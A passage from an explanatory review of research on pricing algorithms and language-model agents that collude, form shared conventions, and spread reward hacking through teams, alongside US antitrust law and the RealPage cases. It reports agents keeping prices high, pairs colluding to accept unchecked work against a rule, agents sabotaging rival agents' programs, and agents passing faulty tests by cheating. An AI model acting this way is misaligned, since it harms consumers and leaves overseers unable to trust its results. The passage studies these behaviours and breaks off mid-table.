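One objection is that the learning takes too long to matter. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds. If shops changed their prices every five minutes, that would take around eight years, and the market would have changed long before then. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that companies could train their programs in simulations first. The experiment with new partners partly supports this reply, since experienced programs learned to collude again much faster. Language models are a stronger answer to the objection, because Keppo's patient pairs settled on high prices after an average of 195 rounds, or about six and a half months with one price change a day.

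Other economists doubt that the high prices in such simulations are collusion. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin, and by den Boer and colleagues, in which programs that haven't explored enough produce prices that only look collusive. Such programs might cut their prices if they had tried more alternatives. This is a serious problem for studies that report only final prices. It is less serious for Calvano's study, which directly observed the punishment and found that each program's strategy was close to the best possible reply to the other's. The question is more open for language models, because there is less evidence of punishment.

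Calvano and colleagues worried that coordination may be easier between programs of the same type. Keppo found that some differences do make coordination harder, especially the difference between a language model and a Q-learning program. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different instructions, and Lee found a similar result for several mixtures of models.

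The simulated markets also leave out much of what shops deal with, such as new products, changing costs and customers who complain. Adding random changes in demand lowered the profit gain in Calvano's market from 85% to between 70% and 80%. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high despite random demand and differences in product quality, but they acknowledge that their market remains simple. The German study best answers this objection because its customers and petrol stations were real, but it concerns older software, so it can't show that language models have the same effect.

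### No agreement to find

Tacit collusion is hard to address under American competition law because the law depends on finding an agreement. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements between two or more parties that restrain trade, such as price fixing. Two shop managers who meet and promise to charge $1.92 have broken the law. Customers pay the same price if each manager only watches the other's price and decides that a cut would be unprofitable, but then the managers have made no agreement.

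Programs leave even less evidence of collusion than managers do. Calvano's Q-learning programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had designed them to collude. An owner may not know that a program is colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its pricing advice would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A shopkeeper given that answer could use the model in good faith and still charge collusive prices.

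Plaintiffs also have to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), a federal conspiracy claim generally has to include facts that rule out that the companies acted independently. In tacit collusion, each company makes its own decisions and in that sense does act independently, so the facts the court requires may not exist.

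Even a court that recognised the problem would struggle to fix it. It can order cartel members to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its rivals' prices, because shops need that information to compete as well as to punish rivals that undercut them.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain the pricing programs and test them in a copy of the market, which they could never do with managers. For example, they could force one program to cut its price and see whether the others punished it. With language models, the test would have to include each company's exact instructions, since a sentence or two can change the result.

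Instructing agents not to collude might also help, but the evidence is mixed. In tests with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that telling agents to avoid collusion changed their behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied models choosing how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. A company that profits from high prices would also have little reason to keep such an instruction.

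### What California and New York changed

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "common" pricing algorithms, which two or more parties use and which draw on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends.

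The law makes it easier to start a case under the Cartwright Act, because a complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible and no longer has to rule out the possibility of independent action. This could help plaintiffs get access to a company's software and messages. But to win, they still have to prove an agreement or coercion. According to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law therefore probably won't prohibit much in practice that was previously legal.

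Legislators dropped a rule in an earlier draft that would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, whether or not anyone had conspired. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that the final version also does not cover companies that use their own proprietary tools. It would therefore not apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts. It is less clear whether it would apply to two shops that separately rent the same language model and give it each other's prices. The model might count as a common algorithm, but someone would still have to show that there was an agreement.

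New York's law is narrower in a different way. It concerns pricing recommendations for rented homes, while California's rules cover algorithms in general, according to Adams James, Ohana and Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*. A rental law can target practices common among landlords, but it doesn't protect drivers buying petrol.

### The RealPage settlements

Most enforcement up to late 2026 has concerned rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed lawsuits accusing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators of using the software to collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements that end the case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

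Government cases continue separately. RealPage has settled with the federal government, but Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states told a court their own claims should go ahead. A federal judge allowed the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia to seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not to bring claims on behalf of residents, whom the private settlements already cover. A judge cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District's own case.

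Settlements compensate renters and may discourage other companies, but they do not establish how a court would have ruled on the software. The allegations were also easier to fit into existing law than the behavior in the experiments would be, because many landlords used one company's product, which gave investigators a central firm to question and records to search. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent could not see any of its rival's past prices. They see this as support for the theory behind the federal case, that shared information helps sellers coordinate. But a ban on sharing private data would leave advertised prices visible, and the programs in Calvano's market needed only each other's prices to learn to collude.

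## Conventions that form among language-model agents

A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. An agent that abandons it alone is usually worse off immediately, so a convention needs no punishment to sustain it, whereas colluding sellers usually rely on punishment to keep prices high. Researchers can produce conventions among language models in the laboratory, then change the agents and see whether the conventions survive.

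### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, which other researchers had already run with human participants. The standard version has 24 copies of one language model. In each round, two copies chosen at random each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.

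Each agent sees only its own last five rounds, including both players' letters and the points. Its instructions describe a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and don't mention a wider group or a change of partner. Agents earn nothing for getting the whole group to agree.

A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how agreement spreads. Agents A and B, both copies of Llama 3.1 70B, meet with empty memories. A plays Q, B plays M, and each loses 50 points. After a failure, an agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter, so A will play M next time with a probability of 95%. If A met B again at once, they would probably swap letters and fail again. But A meets C, which has just matched someone on M and will repeat it with a probability of 99%. The chance that A and C match is

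0.951 × 0.990 + 0.049 × 0.010 ≈ 0.94

If both play M, they gain 100 points, and A will almost certainly play M again in its next round. A's next partner is then more likely to adopt M. This feedback sustains the convention because a letter becomes more rewarding to use as more agents use it.

Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of each model eventually agreed on one letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 "population rounds", a unit of time that scales with the size of the group. Llama 3 groups also reached agreement when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

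The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every round, so that agents could not agree simply by taking the first one. They also quizzed the models on the rules, tried two other wordings, and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, but the agents still reached agreement.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that results like these look the same as data leakage, in which a model repeats what it read in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the experiment studied how a whole group comes to share one name after pairs first settle on different ones. Because the names were random strings, the models could not have learned the winning one from training text. They may still have learned from books how to play coordination games, so the experiment doesn't show that they invented the skill. This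 limitation has little bearing on whether a convention can be shifted once it has formed.

### A preference that no single agent showed

Agents with empty memories chose Q and M about equally often, yet their groups mostly settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. They then tested how firmly each convention held by adding a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter.

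| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

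The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed first with M and then with Q goes back to M 85% of the time. One that has failed first with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By their third round, agents choose M 56% of the time on average, and feedback then leads the whole group to settle on M. A developer who tested single agents only on their first choice would have missed this bias. Claude is a weaker example, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

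The share of committed members needed to overturn a convention varies widely. People in a similar experiment needed a committed minority of about 25%. One committed agent among 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, whereas Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a two-thirds majority was committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure. The comparison is rough because the Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the researchers ran each of their tests only three times.

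By Critch's definitions, these conventions vary widely in robustness and are agent-agnostic only within one model. Any copy of Llama 2 can take another copy's place, but replacing the whole group with copies of Llama 3 could reduce the number of agents needed to change the convention from most of the group to a handful. When a few agents can change a convention, a bad one is easier to correct, but an attacker who controls a few agents can also introduce one.

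Group size also affects the outcome. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), tested four models on eleven pairs of words. To study very large groups, it measured each model's choices once and then simulated agents that chose with the same probabilities. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the group's preference grew stronger as the group grew, and above a certain size the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In a large enough group, the winning word therefore doesn't depend on which agents happened to meet first, but the choice of model can determine it.

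Some apparent conventions arise without interaction. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents of five models matched in all of the first twenty rounds, always on the first name in the list. Chance would give one match in ten. These agents shared a habit from the start rather than learning it from one another, as often happens in a monoculture, a population built on the same or very similar models. In the same study, two models' conventions gave way to a committed minority of 20%, five gave way only at 30% or more, and two held at every size tested.

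How agents are connected affects whether they settle on one convention, even when they all run the same model. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each could play only with three neighbours. Across 432 runs, more rival conventions survived in centralised networks, where agents tend to sit in tight clusters, than in decentralised ones. With longer memory, decentralised networks took longer to settle, while centralised ones settled sooner, often into lasting disagreement. An operator who wants one shared standard could therefore change the connections between agents without changing the agents themselves.

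### When different models share a group

Most of these groups contained copies of a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed different models. Each group had eight agents from each of three models, usually a large, a medium and a small one from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless label, which filled its agents' memories at the start. In each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The agents earned no points and had no goal of reaching agreement.

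In all seven families, the group most often adopted the label of the most capable model. With only two models in equal numbers, the group adopted the stronger one's label in between 67% and 83% of trials in the four families tested. When three models of similar size came from different families, the group adopted their labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is close to chance.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a number *w* for each model, which measures how strongly an agent favours whatever label is most common in its memory. A label's share of what the group says then changes at the rate

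growth rate = *w* × share − (sum of *w* × share² over all labels)

For the three Gemma 4 models, *w* is 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the group, the sum is about 1.02, and the growth rates are

- large model: 3.44 ÷ 3 − 1.02 ≈ +0.13
- medium model: 3.19 ÷ 3 − 1.02 ≈ +0.05
- small model: 2.52 ÷ 3 − 1.02 ≈ −0.18

The unit of time is roughly how long an agent takes to renew its whole memory. The small model's label shrinks first, and then the large model's label overtakes the medium model's. A weaker label can still win if enough of the group starts with it. In a contest between only the large and the small model, the equation predicts that the small model's label will win if it starts with more than 3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 2.52), or about 58%, of the group. Real groups are noisier than the equation, and the large Gemma model's label won 78% of trials rather than all of them.

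Mixing models doesn't reliably stop a convention from forming. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, communities of four different models formed shared names about as well as the strongest of those models did alone. But a mixture can change which convention wins and which model determines it, much as Gemini's high opening prices pulled up other models' prices in Lee's simulated markets.

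### Replacing one of two colluders

Jacobs and Campbell replaced the people in their darkened-room experiment one at a time. Cahyono (2026) used a similar procedure in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of language-model agents that had learned together to ignore a rule.

In each episode, both agents check a piece of code for bugs and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent is allowed to accept only after seeing its partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows this rule must always reject. But agents earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly judges the partner's work, and accepting usually earns more. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and restarted from it many times, making one change each time.

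| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: episodes in which both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told: episodes in which both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and a newcomer replaces one agent: verdicts in which the remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| The same change: verdicts in which the newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
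| Reward continues and a newcomer replaces one agent: pairs that collude again within five episodes | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Reward continues and newcomers replace both agents: pairs that collude again within five episodes | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, the veteran kept breaking the rule but the newcomer never took up the habit, so replacing an agent ended the collusion. While the reward continued, pairs began colluding again. With GPT-6 Luna and Gemini, this happened more often when one veteran stayed than when both agents were new. It also happened in 69 of 90 pairs where the newcomer was a different model.

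Other remedies gave mixed results. Deducting 10 points for each unsupported acceptance had no significant effect. A message naming the violation cut collusive episodes to 19% for GPT-6 Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every case, as did removing the limit on messages. Agents that could read the complete log accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

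This is some of the best evidence so far for Critch's distinction between changing agents and changing their situation. Removing an offender worked only after the incentive was gone, while repairing the channel worked at once, with the offenders still in place. But the groups were only pairs, and a newcomer who joins one veteran faces much less pressure to conform than one who joins 23 agents that already agree.

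Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied larger groups by dividing eight agents into two teams with arbitrary names and having them share out points for ten rounds. When agents had to give something up to give to others, most models came to favour their own team, including strangers with the same team name. Chen also gave agents invented histories. Agents that read about fair sharing, or about their team favouring the other side, showed almost no favouritism. All fifteen OpenAI models followed this pattern, which suggests that a newcomer can adopt a group's norm from a record of past behaviour without having taken part.

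Live play produced less favouritism in the newest models. GPT-6 Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed almost no bias. But Astra responded strongly to an invented history of two hostile teams, so its fairness may depend on how its companions have behaved.

Turnover also destroys information when agents pass on only a summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), each agent in a chain of eight left a short note for its successor. By the end, the chain had progressed only about as far as a single agent that kept its experience had after four lives. A note written by an agent that could consult the full record recovered most of the loss. A lasting record can thus do much of what continuous membership does. Outside the laboratory, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia found in *Copying explains the collective behavior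 of AI agents in the wild* (2026) that short-lived OpenAI agents copied names and wording from wiki pages left by earlier agents.

### Anthropic's experiments with larger tasks

Companies give agents work that is very different from naming a letter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of Claude models wrote software, traded and argued over decisions. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested only its own models.

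The most successful group had 45 agents looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and they reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas where the separate agents had been told to look. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group's members also built their own tools and began to specialise.

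Coordination was harder when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups received only general advice to form teams, others had fixed roles, and others had a chief executive. All the games were bad, and the choice of model affected coordination more than how the group was organised. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents kept proposing conflicting changes that never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflict mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work.

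Many of the agents behaved alike without agreeing to. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents competed to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all began checking the system about 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

A habit that agents merely have in common can look like a convention. Replacing one agent with a different model would reveal the difference, because a newcomer has a reason to adopt a convention that the others follow but no reason to copy a shared habit. Replacing one Claude with an identical Claude wouldn't reveal it. Both conventions and shared habits can do damage on a large scale, but using diverse models is a more promising remedy for shared habits.

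Anthropic also found that groups can fail to use what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups therefore failed mainly because agents didn't mention useful facts or gave them too little weight against the apparent consensus.

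Agents with incompatible instructions had the opposite problem. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models began to sabotage their rivals, for example with scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Sometimes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three versions and the losers gave way. Anthropic found that more capable models were not consistently more cooperative, because some locked out their rivals before negotiating.

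### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in topic forums. This population is much larger than any in the laboratory, and researchers may be able to observe conventions there that form without an experimenter's reward.

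*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites two studies that found that a few agents and posts on Moltbook attract a large share of activity and popularity, much as in human online communities. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. This concentration is weak evidence of shared norms or lasting influence, because a post may gain votes just by appearing at the top of the page, and the agents that vote for it may not change their behavior.

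It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report in which the security company Wiz called Moltbook a network that "any human can control", after finding a database that exposed millions of API keys. Programs use these keys like passwords, so someone who had one could potentially act as the agent it belonged to. An owner can also tell an agent what to post. These possibilities don't show what share of the posts people actually steered, and neither does the number of registered agents.

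Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, argue that observation alone can't separate the causes of agents' behaviour on a live site, because human intervention, the site's design, the similarity of its models and the timing of posts all act at once. They built a small news feed modelled on Moltbook in which they could vary the number of likes and the order of items independently. Their setup is closer to the naming game, where researchers know exactly what each agent has seen.

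Moltbook may also lack the feedback that sustains laboratory conventions. An agent in the naming game loses 50 points whenever it fails to match its partner, but an agent that ignores a forum's habits may lose only some upvotes. Researchers could test whether a habit there is a convention by following agents that joined one forum after the habit's first users had left. If the newcomers adopted the habit there but not in other forums, and their owners hadn't told them to, the forum would be the most likely cause.

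## Cheating that spreads through teams of agents

Agents can copy harmless conventions from each other, such as a shared name, but they can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a programming agent might write code that recognises a test question and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Researchers have mostly treated reward hacking as a fault in single models. If it also spreads between agents, a model that rarely cheats when tested alone could cheat often in a team.

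### Problems that no honest program can pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such cheating in 17 experiments with six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid fixed each experiment's design, sample size and main comparisons in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for every round it worked. At least four in five were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

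Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and required agents that could not finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, but it could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the fault.

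When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 whose members shared a file of their latest code. The system marked code as accepted or rejected based on whether it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This sentence was enough to start the cheating without a bad example. When agents working alone received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

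### Influence or a shared tendency

In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap alone doesn't prove that agents influenced one another. Suppose half of all teams get a problem on which 90% of agents cheat whatever they see, and the other half get one on which nobody cheats. Agents with a cheating teammate would have the first problem, so about 90% of them would cheat, and almost no other agents would, even though no agent had influenced another. The same doubt applies to the message boards that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that found the board may already have been exploring how to cheat.

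Random assignment removes this doubt. Agents chosen at random to see a cheat are no more inclined to cheat beforehand than the others, so a later difference must come from what they saw. Vaid applied this logic by preparing the shared file in advance, so that some agents found a real agent's cheat in it and others did not. Both groups ran on the same model and worked on the same problems.

| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
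|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% cheated | 17% cheated |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat made all three models much more likely to cheat. Luna's cheating rate rose by 52 percentage points, well below the 90-point gap in the live teams, probably because many Luna agents cheated without any example once they knew how acceptance worked. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

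### Permission and know-how

Seeing an accepted cheat could lead other agents to cheat because they infer that the system permits it, or because they learn how to do it. To test the role of permission, Vaid kept the cheat's code the same and changed the file's description of how it had been received. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered this to 68%. The difference must therefore come from the apparent approval.

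But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Afterwards, 172 agents saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them (34%) still cheated. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so the cheat may have been the only working code these agents saw. Vaid also showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no further difference.

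These explanations call for different remedies. Withdrawing approval removes the permission but leaves the method in the file for the next agent to read.

### New problems and larger groups

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem, even though the new file was empty. In one experiment, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. Both problems came in the same conversation, so the agent could still read the earlier cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore depended mostly on the conversation history. Similarly, once the reward had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in Cahyono's pairs.

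Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in every network cheated in each round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct programs that failed the faulty test. The system did not mark any work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

On one problem, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater did not start all of the cheating. Excluding the planted agents, 11% of a network is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents per network must have started cheating without seeing a cheat. Another experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail can prompt cheating.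 When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, but none did when the file was empty. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, although every network again contained a planted cheater.

### How many new cheats each cheat causes

Whether cheating spreads or dies out depends on *R*, the average number of new cheats that each cheat causes. If *R* is 0.5, one cheat leads to half a new cheat on average, then a quarter, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

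1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

With an *R* of 0.9, the total is still limited, at 10. If *R* is 1.4, the tenth generation alone contains about 29 cheats, and growth continues until few agents remain that could start cheating. Even then, the spread can end early if the first few cheats happen to influence nobody.

In Vaid's networks, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to about 30% over three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round. This factor doesn't measure *R*, because some agents started cheating independently, while others had neighbours that were already cheating or could not change. On the second problem, *R* was close to zero, even though the model and the kind of network were the same. A developer who had tested only that problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

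Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, warn against calculating *R* from tests with a single handover. The models they tested took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they had to continue another agent's harmful work. These tests show how readily a model adopts bad behaviour, but *R* also depends on how many other agents the behaviour reaches before someone corrects it.

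Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, came closer to measuring *R* by following cheats along chains of agents. They started each chain with a small model that had learned in training to trick the testing software. The next agent, which had no such training, saw some of its passing programs as examples and wrote its own. Each later agent saw only the passing programs of the one before it. For cheats that are still rare,

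*R* = *k* × *a* ÷ *s*

where *k* is the number of example programs an agent sees, *a* is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *s* is the chance that its program passes when it has seen no cheats. More examples mean more chances to encounter a cheat. Dividing by *s* accounts for competition, because cheats make up a smaller share of the passing programs when honest work also passes.

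Suppose agents see five programs and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time. On easy tasks, where 80% of programs pass, *R* is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. If cheats make up 4% of the examples at first, their share falls to 2.5% and then to 1.6%. On hard tasks, where the agents are just as willing to cheat but only 30% of programs pass, *R* is about 1.67, and the share rises from 4% to 6.7% and then to 11%.

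When the copied code contained comments justifying the trick, Hu and colleagues estimated an *R* of 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). Without such comments, *R* was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, so later agents passed on a more contagious version. When the researchers added honest programs that passed, cheating persisted if these made up about 36% of the candidates but died out at 53%, close to the threshold the formula predicted. Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no correct program could pass and compete with the cheats.

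In several of these chains, cheating continued after the agent that introduced it had gone, as the planted norm did in Jacobs and Campbell's darkened-room experiment. But replacing one model with another could greatly change the outcome. Given five examples of one trick, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 74% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. This reverses the pattern in Vaid's study, where the OpenAI models cheated and a newer Claude did not, so neither study supports a general ranking of companies.

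A low rate of cheating on the first attempt can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5's first program failed and it received the error messages, it then cheated in about 15% of cases with three examples and 25% with ten. Hu and colleagues add that some models may copy few cheats because they don't know how to, rather than because they are unwilling. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time.

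Agents that cheat can also be given more work. Hu and colleagues had coordinating agents assign each task to one of four programmer agents after seeing the programmers' past results. Several coordinators chose the cheating programmer more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, although the coordinators did not cheat in their own work. If the team shares its code, assigning more tasks to the cheater gives other agents more cheats to copy.

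### Majorities, experts and fixed roles

Groups of agents can also fail without copying each other's cheating. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested for 15 possible failures, including excessive deference, competition that hurts everyone, and roles that stop agents from reacting to new information.

Their clearest result shows that agents can defer to an authority who is wrong. Five agents worked in sequence on a medical treatment plan. The second recommended the correct plan based on clinical guidelines, while the third played a senior doctor who preferred a wrong one. When the last two agents had no information about the doctor's status, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, it was wrong in all ten, even though the instructions also included a warning that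 authorities can be mistaken. Changing that description fixed the problem completely. This is not a robust process in Critch's sense, because the mistake passed through the sequence only once and no feedback sustained it.

Majorities also influenced agents' decisions, which helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong. In one test, seven agents relied on popular sources that reported a false story, and three relied on specialist sources that corrected it. The agent that summarised their findings reached the wrong verdict in six of ten runs, though the false story also had more prominent sources, so numbers alone may not explain the result. In another test, a moderator who initially favoured the right repair for a phone faced seven analysts who wanted the wrong one and three engineers who wanted the right one. The moderator sided with the analysts in every run. When the engineers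 were in the majority, a moderator who started out wrong switched to their correct answer in three-quarters of runs.

The competition over computing power shows how sensible individual choices can hurt a group. Five agents shared 20 units, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the total exceeded 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20 ÷ total)². If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others still ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and they get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. Telling agents to put the system's limit first reduced the waste but did not eliminate it.

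In a similar test, three agents needed 30 hours on a processor, but only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. The first agent did this in four of six trials, always for the third agent. When the favour was free, these two tended to take all the cheap hours, which left the second agent unable to finish. An $80 fee made such alliances short-lived, even though the agents' goals stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also found unwanted cooperation among sellers, who raised prices or kept them high in 4 of 15 runs. In other cases, agents cooperated too little. When two of a project's three necessary jobs paid badly, the agents left work unclaimed in all three runs, although they knew that the project would fail.

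Assigned roles kept agents from asking useful questions. When working alone, GPT-4o asked for clarification of an ambiguous request, but it never did so as part of a team that planned trips or placed trades. When a user didn't say which Springfield they meant, one planner picked one without asking. In another trading team, the user's initial orders became harmful as the news changed, and the agents adapted early in only one of 12 runs. Models also differed in how firmly they kept to a role. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points while it waited for items. Gemini 2.5 Flash started fetching items itself in nine of ten runs, whereas GPT-4o mini always stayed in its role.

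Most of these conditions had three to ten runs, and the models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The experiments are more useful for showing which details of a team's design can change its behaviour.

### Correcting the cheat, the record or the rule

Rejecting a cheat is the most obvious fix, but it only marks one piece of work as rejected and leaves the code where other agents can read it. Reviewers can also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original tests.

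Changing what teammates see can work better, depending on where and when they see it. The table gives results from several of Vaid's experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Share that cheated without it | Share that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
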